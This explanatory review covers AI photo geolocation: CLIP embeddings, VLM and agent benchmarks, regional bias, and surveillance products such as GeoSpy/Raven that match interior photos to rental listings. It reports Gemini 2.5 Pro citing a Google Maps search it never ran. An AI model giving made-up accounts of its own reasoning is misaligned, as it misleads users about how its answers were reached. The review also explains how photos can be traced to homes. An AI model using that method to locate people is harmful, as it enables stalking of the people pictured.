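A model can also learn to recognize the equipment used to take a photo. Suppose a system identifies a certain country from its landscape 60% of the time, and a dirty lens has left a faint smudge on every Street View image from that country. If the system learns to spot the smudge, it could score nearly 100% on other Street View images from there. On tourists' phone photos, it would still score 60%, or less if it relied on the smudge instead of learning much about the landscape.

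Street-level images are prone to this problem because a few vehicles and cameras often cover a whole region. Expert GeoGuessr players use such marks deliberately, and Talreja and colleagues put them in a separate category when sorting the clues in experts' explanations.

CLIP's embeddings contain traces of the camera that took the photo. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025) collected 356,459 Flickr photos with camera data and covered the central 95% of each one, so that its subject would reveal little about the camera. A linear probe still identified the camera's maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type model and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for random guessing.

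The traces can also affect which photos count as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photo of each pair to search for the other. One model's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the search photo. A locator that compares embeddings, as PIGEON does in its last step, might therefore favor places photographed with a similar camera, but the researchers did not test geolocation.

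A better test shares no places or equipment with the training data. For this reason, OpenStreetView-5M leaves a 1 km gap between training and test images and draws the two sets from separate runs of images. Astruc and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still benefit from recognizing a vehicle, since the same car may have contributed to both sets on different days.

Some results suggest that locators learn more than signs of the camera equipment. Astruc and colleagues trained the same small prediction network on several frozen encoders. It named the right country for 56.5% of test images with StreetCLIP's encoder and 53.3% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. StreetCLIP had learned from Google's images, but the test images came from Mapillary, so recognizing Google's cars can't explain its lead. StreetCLIP was based on a version of CLIP for larger images, which may explain part of the lead. *AI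 Knows Where You Are* (2025) compared Street View images of Seoul with photos the researchers took themselves. Most of the VLMs were more accurate on the researchers' photos at the 0.1 and 20 km thresholds, probably because these photos were sharper and had clearer text.

### Do a VLM's stated reasons match the clues it depends on?

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) categorizes the clues that appeared in the output of three vision-language models when they located photos from California. The most common categories included regional styles, architecture, vegetation, lighting, license plates and street signs. The models may also have used clues that did not appear in their output.

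A model can produce plausible reasons without seeing the photo. Talreja and colleagues told a language model only the city and country and asked it to write an explanation. Its reasons scored 18 out of 100 for agreement with an expert's. Two small VLMs that did see the photos, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, scored 22 and 24, even though they named the right country for 64% and 58% of the scenes. The best VLM, GPT-4.1, scored 44, and the experts' agreement with one another averaged 57.

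The VLMs with low-scoring explanations tended to state a location first and then justify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, cited a roadside post in Czechia as proof that the photo was from Germany. For another photo, it cited a Google Maps search, although it had no access to tools. These scores measure agreement with experts, though, and a model could mention the same roadside post as an expert while basing its answer on something else.

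*GeoCloak* comes closer to testing what the answer depends on, although its purpose is to protect privacy. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 list the location clues in 172 photos, edited the top-ranked clue, and asked o3 to locate the photos again:

| Edit | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| Remove the clue | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Replace the clue | 75.9% | 15.4% |
| Add a misleading clue | 71.4% | 13.2% |

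With the clue removed, o3 missed the right city in only about 11 more photos. Either the clue had not mattered much, or the rest of the photo was enough. In one example, a model located a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, mainly by a Tiffany & Co. storefront. After the researchers removed the storefront, the model gave the same answer and cited other clues. When they added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban writer, the model changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida. So a written clue can change a model's answer, but the model may not need the clue it gives as its main reason.

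The researchers also compared top-ranked clues with others, each time keeping whichever of the three edits moved o3's guess furthest. City accuracy fell to 9.4% when they edited the top-ranked clue, 16.3% for a random clue and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. This might suggest that o3 knows which clues it depends on, but the ranking mostly reflects size:

score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the image) + 0.2 × relevance

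Suppose o3 gives a building that fills 40% of the image a relevance of 1, and a sign that fills 1% a relevance of 0.5. The building scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, and the sign scores 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89, so the sign ranks higher even though o3 rated it half as relevant. A fairer test would rank clues by relevance alone, and compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing areas of the same size that o3 did not mention.

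*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a more direct test for VLMs in general. The test edits the image features cited in a model's explanation, then checks whether the answer and the explanation both change accordingly. A model scores poorly if its new answer is correct but its explanation still cites a feature that is no longer in the image.

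### Are these the clues that activate region neurons?

The two sets of clues overlap. Region neurons respond to architecture and written place names, and the Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to coniferous forest. Region neurons also respond to flags, maps, famous people and faces, which make up little of most street scenes. Goh and colleagues did not report region neurons responding to utility poles, road markings or roadside posts.

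This overlap doesn't show that region neurons help a locator use the clues. Lee and colleagues measured changes in a model's answers but did not record its neurons. Goh and colleagues recorded neurons but did not test how removing clues affects geolocation. The two groups also studied different networks, and distinguishing Hollywood from Koreatown requires more detail than most region neurons seem to provide.

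Researchers could look for a connection between these clues and the region neurons in RN50x4 by removing vegetation or signs from photos and recording the neurons' activations. If CLIP stopped naming Japan mainly in photos where the Japan neuron's activation fell, the clue might be affecting CLIP's answer through that neuron. They could check by restoring the neuron's original activation, with the clue still removed, and seeing whether CLIP named Japan again.

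## How accurate are the systems of 2025 and 2026, and for which places?

The best recent systems place about half of the photos in IM2GPS3k within 25 km of their true locations, and the best general VLMs name the right country for about 90% of clear street scenes. Accuracy is lower in Africa, in less developed regions and in sparsely populated areas. Systems also rank differently on different tests, so a single score is a poor guide to how well a system would do on someone's own photos.

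### From embeddings to agents

A locator such as GeoCLIP matches a photo to known places. A VLM receives a photo and a question, and can write down clues and candidate places before it answers. It doesn't need geocells or a gallery, and it can use what it learned from text, such as which countries sell a certain brand of beer.

But a VLM on its own is limited to what it learned in training. *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone number on a shop sign. A model that hasn't learned which region the number belongs to may still output one that sounds plausible. A VLM's coordinates can also fall outside the city it has named. On 300 photos from China, GPT-5's coordinates matched its named city 94% of the time, compared with only 60% for GLOBE-7B, a small VLM trained for geolocation.

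An agent is a model that can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. With a map or a search engine, it can look up the phone number instead of guessing.

Some of these systems still use CLIP-type encoders. According to Locatelli and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 uses a frozen CLIP image encoder and Gemma 3 uses a frozen SigLIP encoder. Systems built specifically to locate photos still benefit from such encoders too. A small version of DIG, the system in *X Marks the Spot*, named the right country for 82.6% of OpenStreetView-5M images with features from StreetCLIP and DINOv3, but for 77.7% without StreetCLIP. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 may use undisclosed image encoders, so findings about CLIP's neurons may not apply to them.

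### How Thinking with Map finds a place

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Map*, connected an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B, to the map services of Google and AMAP, a Chinese company owned by Alibaba. The agent works in a loop:

1. It examines the photo, zooms in on details if necessary, and proposes possible places.
2. It searches the map for something in the photo, such as the name of a restaurant, and receives a list of matches.
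3. It opens the details of a match, or a map or satellite image of the area, and checks whether the surroundings fit the photo.
4. It updates its candidates and repeats the search until it is confident or reaches its limit. Then it returns coordinates.

For example, a photo might show a pharmacy next to a primary school. The pharmacy chain may have hundreds of branches, but the map will show only a few beside a school.

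The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve how the model uses these tools. The model makes several attempts at each training photo, and each attempt earns a reward that depends on its error: 1 within 500 meters, 0.8 within 2 km, 0.6 within 10 km, 0.4 within 25 km, 0.2 within 200 km, 0.1 within 750 km and 0 beyond that. Four attempts with errors of 300 meters, 8 km, 100 km and 2,000 km would earn 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.45. Training makes the steps of the two above-average attempts more likely and those of the other two less likely.

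The finished system makes up to four independent attempts to locate each photo. A second VLM reads all the attempts, including the map results, and selects the most plausible answer.

Ji and colleagues tested the agent on 2,500 recent street-level photos from China. They counted a photo as easy if at least two of three models (GPT-5, o3 and a larger Qwen3-VL) placed it within 10 km, and as hard otherwise. These are the results for the 1,901 hard photos:

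| System | 500 m | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B alone | 0.2% | 14.2% | 52.8% |
| + map tools | 10.8% | 19.1% | 38.3% |
| + reinforcement learning | 12.3% | 31.6% | 67.2% |
| + four attempts and a verifier | 14.9% | 34.4% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google Search and Maps | 4.0% | 29.6% | 67.5% |

(The table leaves out GPT-5 and o3, because the hard photos are by definition ones on which these models tended to fail.)

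Before the extra training, the map tools greatly improved accuracy at street level but reduced it at country level. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong search results, which can lead the model to a different part of the country. Reinforcement learning more than reversed this loss. On the easy and hard photos together, map tools raised the share that the untrained model placed within 500 meters of the true location from 1.1% to 16.2%, while general web search raised it to only 1.8%.

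The conditions of this test favor the agent. AMAP supplied the photos, each centered on a shop or other point of interest, and the agent could search AMAP's listings. It had also trained on another 2,500 photos from the same collection. On photos of places in the United States, the agent still located more photos to within 500 meters than Gemini 3 Pro did (20.5% to 16.3%), but fewer to within 25 km (30.2% to 37.0%).

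### LocationAgent and image search

LocationAgent needs no extra training. One component selects which clue to check, and another runs the tools, which include text and image search. A third records the evidence and the remaining candidates so that the agent doesn't repeat searches or invent evidence.

LocationAgent placed 52.3% of the 300 Chinese photos within 1 km of their true locations and all of them within 200 km. GPT-5 placed 7.7% within 1 km, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 8.7%. In a separate comparison of tools, the full agent placed 54.3% within 1 km. This fell to 36.3% without text search, 21.3% without image search and 2.0% without any tools.

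The source of the photos may explain why image search helped so much. Players of Tuxun, a Chinese geography game, had uploaded them as puzzles for others to solve with web search, and annotators kept only the ones they could locate. An image search might therefore find the same picture or a page that names the place. LocationAgent would probably do much worse on a new photo of an ordinary street.

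### Recent scores side by side

Two other papers from 2026 allow comparisons with newer models. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how several VLMs did on IM2GPS3k. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) introduces an agent called GeoPAVE and compares it with general VLMs on a test set called PAVED. The dates in the table are those of the papers that report the scores:

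| Test photos | System | Type | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3k | DIG (Nov 2026) | Dedicated, uses StreetCLIP | 48.6% | 60.8% | 75.3% |
| IM2GPS3k | GPT-5.2 (Apr 2026) | VLM | 37.8% | 48.8% | 62.2% |
| IM2GPS3k | Qwen3-VL-30B (Apr 2026) | VLM | 36.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| PAVED | GPT-5.5 (Aug 2026) | VLM | 39.4% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| PAVED | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Aug 2026) | VLM | 57.5% | 63.4% | 77.2% |
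| PAVED | GeoPAVE (Aug 2026) | Agent | 60.0% | 69.4% | 85.9% |
| 300 Chinese photos | GeoCLIP (Jan 2026) | Dedicated, uses CLIP | 16.3% | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| 300 Chinese photos | GPT-5 (Jan 2026) | VLM | 40.3% | 55.3% | 81.0% |
| 300 Chinese photos | LocationAgent (Jan 2026) | Agent | 82.0% | 100% | 100% |

By the share of photos located within 25 km, DIG beats GPT-5.2 by 11 points on the Flickr photos, and GPT-5 beats GeoCLIP by 24 points on the Chinese photos. GeoCLIP dates from 2023, but RFM-YFCC, a dedicated system from 2025, reached only 20.3% on the same Chinese photos. The dedicated systems were trained on Flickr photos, so they have an advantage when the test photos also come from Flickr. General VLMs seem to depend less on one source of photos.

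GeoPAVE is modestly more accurate than the model inside it, Gemini 3.0 Flash. That model alone placed 54.7% of the PAVED photos within 25 km, and the agent added about five points.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

A model may score well on an old benchmark partly because it saw some of the photos in training. Li, Xiao and colleagues note that small VLMs trained for geolocation place 40% to 60% of photos within 25 km on public benchmarks. On the Chinese photos, two such models placed only 13% and 21% within that distance. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between the training data and the older benchmarks, although the Chinese photos may also be harder for these models.

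Web search creates a similar problem even if the model has never seen the photo. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sends the photo to search engines such as Google and Yandex and reads the pages they return. One test used 1,000 photos, mostly from Flickr, and a search engine could find the originals. The researchers therefore also used 500 photos from California that another group had collected in April 2025.

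Missing answers can lower a model's score as much as wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues count "unknown" as incorrect, and their agent gave that answer less than half as often as the models without its tools, so some of its improvement may come from guessing more often. Missing or unusable answers might also explain why Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 78.8% of the PAVED photos within 750 km but, in the other paper, only 26.8% of the IM2GPS3k photos.

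The type of photo also makes a large difference. Li, Yu and colleagues tested ten models on 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries and on 2,929 photos from Google Maps listings in the United States. They had removed street scenes with too few clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right city for 44.1% of the street scenes, with a median error of 4.2 km. For the Google Maps photos, many of them taken indoors, it identified the right city for 26.4%, with a median error of 150 km. Personal photos are probably more like the Google Maps photos.

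Users sometimes want to check a location they already have in mind. *GeoContext* (2026) asked five models to confirm or reject claimed locations, and measured the results with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model separates true claims from false ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.32 when the false location was in the nearest distance band and 1.95 when it was in the farthest. If half the claims were true and the model had no bias toward either answer, these scores would correspond to about 56% and 84% correct. A VLM's confirmation is therefore better evidence of the general region than of the exact spot.

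### Can VLMs beat the best players?

Mao and colleagues gave 23 VLMs an offline copy of Street View in which they could turn, zoom and move. On 42 rounds from world championship finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two finalists' guesses. The averages correspond to errors of about 207 and 70 km.

When the researchers removed the option to walk, Opus 4.8 improved to 4,646 points, equivalent to about 110 km. Walking uses up some of the 40 steps a model may take, and for the strongest models, the starting panorama seems to contain enough clues. The remaining gap of 124 points is close to the 128-point standard error in the model's main result. The models had more time than the finalists' one minute per round but, unlike the finalists, had no map on which to place their guess.

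The human lead in this test is therefore small and uncertain. The 23 models include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so newer models may do better.

Nearly 46% of all championship attempts in this benchmark earned zero points, mostly because the model answered "I do not know" or ran out of steps. Claude Fable 5 averaged 2,821 points, but it ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 rounds. If those rounds earned nothing, it averaged about 4,390 in the others, slightly more than Opus 4.8's overall average, although the rounds it didn't finish may have been harder.

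Web access raised the championship scores of only seven of the 13 models that Mao and colleagues tested with it. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score, from 2,016 to 3,999, mainly because it stopped abstaining. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent its steps on searches and scored zero in every round.

The models were also much better at naming countries than streets. In a separate task, the five strongest named the right country for 82% to 89% of 27 locations, but the right street for only three to five of 11, even though they could move to a street sign.

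Current VLMs can far outperform ordinary players, though they still trail a world championship finalist. In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models also moved through street imagery, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference. The model named the right city 50.1% of the time, and the human reference 7.1%.

### Accuracy in Africa

Salgado Uribe, Bosch and Chenal (2024), in *Regional biases in image geolocation estimation*, tested ISNs, the classifier from 2018, on 100 photos from SenseCity Africa, a crowd-sourced collection. They sampled from all five major regions of the continent and compared the results with IM2GPS3k:

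| Test photos | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS3k | 9.7% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 49.2% | 66.0% |
| 100 African photos | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 37.0% |

ISNs placed 29% of the African photos in high-income countries, although none were taken in one. The sample is small, and the two sets differ in content because IM2GPS3k contains many tourist sights. But ISNs made the same kind of error within IM2GPS3k, placing about 35% of the photos from Sub-Saharan Africa in Western countries.

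We cannot infer how large the gap is for current models from these results, which are for an older system. A VLM also has other sources of knowledge about African cities.

### Richer and poorer regions

*AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) provides a more even comparison, because all its images come from Street View. The researchers tested four VLMs on 1,200 images. One part covers 60 cities in 43 countries, and the other covers 60 cities in six countries, so the researchers could compare large and small cities within a country.

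The best city accuracy was 53.8%. According to the published abstract, accuracy was 12.5% lower in less developed regions than in developed ones, and 17.0% lower in sparsely populated areas than in densely populated ones. The models also named some cities too often, consistently choosing Sydney for images from Australia and favoring larger cities in Brazil, Nigeria and Russia. Someone in a small Australian town might therefore be harder to locate than someone in central Lagos, although the study does not make that comparison.

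Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries in their street scenes, calculating accuracy for each country with more than 20 images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 almost always named the country correctly in North America, Russia and Australia, and all ten models did well in the United States, Australia and Western Europe. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 11B, often scored below 60%, and close to zero in a few countries. Accuracy also varied within the United States, where California and Florida were among the easiest states.

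Country accuracy can overstate how well a system locates photos from large countries. A guess in the wrong part of Australia still counts as correct, while a much smaller error that crosses the border between Togo and Benin counts as wrong. Distance error is a better measure for comparing such places.

*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies of regional differences. EarthWhere found gaps of up to 42% between the best and worst regions, and KoreaGEO found that predictions within South Korea shift toward urban centers.

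### Do fewer region neurons cause lower accuracy?

Only about 4% of the region neurons in RN50x4 respond to parts of Africa, and locators do worse on African photos. These two facts alone don't show that CLIP-based systems do worse there because they have too few neurons for the continent.

The results for ISNs count against this as a general explanation, because ISNs is older than CLIP and its errors can't have come from CLIP's region neurons. A shortage of training photos could explain them. About 4.9% of the photos in the original IM2GPS collection come from within 200 km of London, while only 2.1% of the photos in IM2GPS3k come from Sub-Saharan Africa.

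Having too few photos and captions from Africa could also give CLIP both fewer neurons for African regions and less knowledge of what African places look like. The two would then occur together even if the neurons played no part in locating photos. Pouget and colleagues got better results with training pairs collected globally, which supports the importance of data. But they did not count region neurons, so those neurons may have contributed to the improvement.

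The number of photos probably isn't the whole explanation either. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) found in *Flickr Africa* that non-local photographers took many of the Flickr photos from Africa. Visitors may photograph wildlife and famous sights more often than the streets where most people live, so adding more photos of the same kind might do little to help a system locate a picture of a residential street.

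People in the photo can also mislead a system. Niccoli and colleagues took 329 photos, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to make 28 versions of each, adding a person whose apparent race, gender and clothing varied. Adding someone whose apparent race did not match the region lowered continent-level accuracy by 16% to 47%, depending on the model. For some groups, adding someone whose apparent race matched the region raised accuracy. The generator altered the backgrounds slightly and the added person hid part of the scene, but control experiments suggest that neither change fully explains the drop.

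GeoCLIP, one of the systems tested, contains an unchanged CLIP encoder. This fits the finding that an Africa neuron in RN50x4 often responds to people's ethnicity. But GeoCLIP uses a different CLIP network, and nobody measured its neurons in this experiment.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Keep CLIP frozen and train GeoCLIP on many more African photos. If the gap in accuracy closes, the unchanged neurons were not what limited it.
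- Train several CLIP models on the same data with different random starting points. Some may form more Africa neurons than others by chance, as seems to have happened with the UK neuron. If those models do no better on African photos, the number of neurons probably matters little.
- Switch off the Africa neurons in one model, and check whether accuracy falls more for African photos than for others.

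The first experiment requires the fewest resources. It could rule out the neurons as the main obstacle, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the encoder might lack information about African places for reasons unrelated to region neurons.

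## Who uses photo geolocation for surveillance and investigation?

Police agencies, threat intelligence companies, journalists and curious members of the public use software to work out where photos were taken. The best-documented commercial product is GeoSpy, now called Raven, which at least two US police agencies have bought. Much less is publicly known about how those agencies use it, and most accounts of solved cases come from the company or its business partners.

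### The PIGEON researchers withhold their model

In 2023, Haas and colleagues published PIGEON's code so that other academics could check their work, but kept the trained weights private. They described photo geolocation as a dual-use technology, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. The benefits they listed included navigation, geography teaching and visual investigations by journalists. In discussing the risks, they cited earlier research that used Street View images to infer an area's income, race, education and voting patterns.

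They also said that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first leading system in five years without military funding. The US Department of Defense had supported the research behind TransLocator, and the US Army the research behind GeoDecoder.

Withholding PIGEON's weights could only slow others down, since someone with similar images and enough skill could presumably train a comparable model. PIGEON's code and the original CLIP were public, and one of the students told Brumfiel that their dataset of around 500,000 Street View images was "not that much data".

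Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that such technology would almost certainly become widely available. He worried about stalking, corporate tracking and governments checking people's photos for signs that they had visited countries on a watchlist. He also wondered what a company like Google could do if students could build PIGEON. At the time, Google's feature for estimating photo locations used a catalog of about a million landmarks rather than the company's 220 billion Street View images.

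### GeoSpy opens to everyone, then closes

A public tool, GeoSpy, appeared almost immediately after PIGEON. Dan Heinen was an AI research engineer at a defense contractor near Boston in 2023 when he learned about PIGEON and was inspired to build GeoSpy, according to *Places & Faces*, a profile published by Bee Maps, one of his suppliers of street images. He made it as a side project with his twin brothers and announced it on Reddit, according to *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025). Bee Maps says GeoSpy had more than half a million monthly users within months. Heinen's company is Graylark Technologies.

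The news site 404 Media tested the free version of GeoSpy in January 2025 for its article *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*. GeoSpy correctly placed an image of a man harassing a woman in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, helped by a readable hotel sign. It also recognized New York City in grainy security footage of the killing of a health insurance executive. But it placed a photo of the Los Angeles fires in Huntington Beach, south of the city.

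404 Media reported that some members of GeoSpy's Discord chat group had asked for help finding specific women or the homes of YouTubers. Other members often objected, and so did Heinen. When a user asked about adding images of hotel rooms and car interiors, he replied that GeoSpy was able to do this but that it could lead to problems, mostly stalking.

A day after 404 Media contacted Heinen for comment, GeoSpy closed its free version and limited access to police, businesses and government bodies. Heinen had already called the public site a demo in September 2024 and described the law enforcement models as "the real work". Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, was an investor and a customer.

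### From a rough area to an exact building

GeoSpy's first system estimated the area where a photo was taken, with a typical accuracy of 1 to 25 km according to the company. Many investigators wanted an address, so the company announced a second system in November 2024. GeoSpy's *Superbolt* (2024) describes this system, which compares a photo with stored street-level images that have known coordinates and returns the location of the image with the most similar embedding. A single city can require millions of reference images.

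PIGEON also ends by comparing a photo with known places, but it had only 100,000 of them for the whole world. Superbolt covers a much smaller area in far more detail. The company trained its network on 46 million images and says that a match can be accurate to within meters. Superbolt can't correctly match a photo from a city for which it has no reference images, so an investigator would first use the estimation tool to choose a search area.

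GeoSpy (2025) illustrated the method with a Craigslist advertisement for a car. Superbolt matched the buildings behind the car to an exact spot in San Francisco. The advertisement already named the city, which was in Superbolt's database. The company chose the example itself and published no error rate with it.

### Does GeoSpy contain CLIP?

Graylark describes Superbolt's network as its own, but does not say in either company article whether it trained the network from scratch or started from CLIP or another existing model. Heinen has said his team built GeoSpy as a demo based on a research study, and Bee Maps names PIGEON as his inspiration. PIGEON's weights were private, so he presumably could not use the trained model, but he could have combined PIGEON's public code with CLIP.

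Published sources therefore connect CLIP to GeoSpy by method but don't document that GeoSpy was built from CLIP, so findings about region neurons may not apply to GeoSpy at all.

Its early public version seems to have used a language model, since its guesses came with explanations in full sentences. By August 2025, Heinen was telling Silverman that using a large language model for geolocation was like doing surgery with a chainsaw instead of a scalpel.

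*Geospot*, a consumer app that guessed a user's location from one image, has a clearer connection to CLIP. Its developer writes that the app used GeoCLIP until he trained his own embedding model. GeoCLIP contains OpenAI's CLIP image encoder unchanged.

### What the police bought

In October 2024, an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division emailed Graylark to ask for one license to start, but said any purchase would be about a year away. Heinen later quoted $5,000 per user per year for 350 searches, or about $14 a search. *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (Cox, 2025) reports on the emails, which 404 Media obtained through a public records request.

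The week that article appeared, Heinen posted a demonstration using a tweet that blamed sanctuary cities for a killing in Los Angeles. (Sanctuary cities limit how much their police help federal immigration authorities.) In it, a user cropped a doorbell camera video to show only a house in the background, and GeoSpy returned coordinates and a property address. The demonstration shows how the company promoted GeoSpy, but it does not show that any agency used it for immigration enforcement.

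The first confirmed purchases became public on February 12, 2026. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (2026) cites internal emails showing that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida had both bought access to GeoSpy and planned to use it in criminal investigations. One Miami-Dade email described a pilot in the Cyber Crimes Bureau and said early tests showed promise for developing leads. A brief web search found no contract or purchase order, so it is unclear what either agency paid or how many people have access.

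The emails are good evidence that police bought GeoSpy, but not that it solved cases. The main source for that claim is the company Graylark, which says a police department used GeoSpy to find a fugitive who had posted a photo of his car on Instagram. The photo had no GPS data and showed a new development that was barely on public maps. Graylark says the police still had a location within 20 minutes and made an arrest, but it did not name the department, so the story is hard to check.

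Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, got access to GeoSpy and found it "not very accurate". Cox's article gives no figures for Quintin's tests. Quintin and Graylark could both be right, since such a system may do well in a city with dense reference images and badly elsewhere.

### Matching a room to a property listing

Graylark was advertising indoor searches by July 2025, when Heinen posted a video in which GeoSpy produced an address from a frame of a TikTok video that showed an interior wall. Sometime between February and October 2026, the company changed GeoSpy's name to Raven. On October 12, Cox (2026) reported in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that Raven could now identify the home where a photo was taken.

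TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes a company demonstration in which Heinen searched a region for a photo of a washing machine and dryer. 404 Media confirmed that the text in Raven's results came from listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo, and another demonstration appeared to include photos from Zillow, a property site. Airbnb said it was reviewing the matter, and Zillow said its terms forbid automated copying of its data. Vrbo did not comment.

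The quotations show that Raven draws on rental listings, but not how Graylark obtained the listings or how often the tool finds the right home. TechSpot mentions no independent test. Four days after his first report, Cox (2026), in *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo*, wrote more cautiously that Raven "now says it can" pinpoint a house. It is also unclear whether either police agency has used the feature. TechSpot's headline says that police are using AI to locate homes, but the article only gives evidence that two agencies have the tool.

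Recognizing a room is a different task from recognizing a region. A region neuron for Japan groups many different things together, so it can respond to a street that CLIP has never seen. To match a room, a system must instead ignore what thousands of laundry rooms have in common and find details unique to one, such as a stained tile next to a crooked pipe. It also needs an earlier photo of that room, linked to an address.

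Graylark has not explained in detail how Raven does this. According to TechSpot, the tool picks out distinctive details and looks for other images of the same property, even if they differ from the investigator's photo. That goes further than an ordinary reverse image search, which mainly finds copies of a picture. But Raven can't find a home unless its database includes a photo of it, from a listing or another source.

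Matches from larger searches are also less reliable. Suppose a region has 50,000 listed homes with 20 photos each, and an unrelated photo looks like a match once in every 200,000 comparisons. Searching all one million photos would produce about five false matches on average. Searching only a district with 2,000 listed homes would reduce that average to 0.2. If the home being sought was never listed, every match is false.

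Mistakes also have different consequences. A system that estimates regions might confuse two similar coastlines, but most people would understand that its answer is approximate. A room matcher's mistake gives the police a specific address where somebody else may live. Heinen describes a match as a lead for investigators to verify.

### ChatGPT users try it themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that could reason about images. Many people then discovered that they could ask ChatGPT to guess where a photo was taken, without a specialized product. The programmer Simon Willison described trying this in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He used a photo without obvious landmarks and a one-sentence prompt. He first had to turn off ChatGPT's memory, because the model would otherwise use information from his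 earlier conversations. Some of the impressive guesses that people shared online may have relied on such information.

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player just below the game's top division, ran a more careful test, which Willison (2025) summarized in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Over five rounds, o3 scored slightly more points, although Patterson had the better guess in three of them. Five rounds are too few to establish which is better. Patterson also added false GPS data to some images. One set of coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, but o3 rejected them because the scene looked like the coffee-growing Andes, which shows that the model was not simply reading metadata.

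Commentators pointed out that a stranger could use the feature to locate someone from an Instagram Story. In a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), OpenAI responded that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and monitored for abuse. But OpenAI also listed "identifying locations in emergency response" as one of the models' uses, and did not say that they would refuse to locate a photo.

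Two months later, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photos and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search that was already free. Only a few ChatGPT models did better than Google Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). The new models therefore added little at the time for someone identifying a tourist sight. They may have added more for photos with no similar picture online, which reverse image search handles poorly. Models have improved considerably since then, as the previous section explains.

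### Rescuing victims and checking war footage

Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* calls geolocation one of the main methods of open source research, which relies on publicly available material. A reporter who receives a video of an attack has to know where it was filmed before using it as evidence. Finding the location by hand can take a long time, so researchers look for ways to automate parts of the work.

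The reported successes of automatic locators are harder to confirm:

- **Abused and trafficked people.** Heinen says police have used GeoSpy to investigate child abuse material. Bee Maps describes a rescue in which an agency got an approximate location from a photo, then worked with local authorities to search for a vehicle with license plate readers. Neither account names an agency.
- **War footage.** Christopher Ahlberg, Recorded Future's chief executive, told 404 Media that locating images, such as those from the war in Ukraine, was very helpful to his customers. He gave no specific case, and his company has a financial interest in GeoSpy.
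- **Fraud.** Heinen says people have used GeoSpy to detect apartment listings that were not in the advertised city.

These uses are plausible, and the trafficking story shows how even a rough estimate could help police decide which local cameras to check. But none of the accounts includes enough detail for an outsider to verify it. A stronger account would include the agency's name, the tool's output, and how investigators confirmed the location. Police may have legitimate reasons to keep such details secret, particularly when the victims are children, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the tools don't help.

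### Privacy International's list of harms

On February 25, 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on the risks of photo geolocation by vision-language models. It came out of a joint project with the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

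The researchers had described their tests the previous year in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 25 models on four sets of photos. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images that resembled social media posts. The abstract does not say how close a guess had to be to count as correct, so this figure can't be compared directly with the scores in the previous section.

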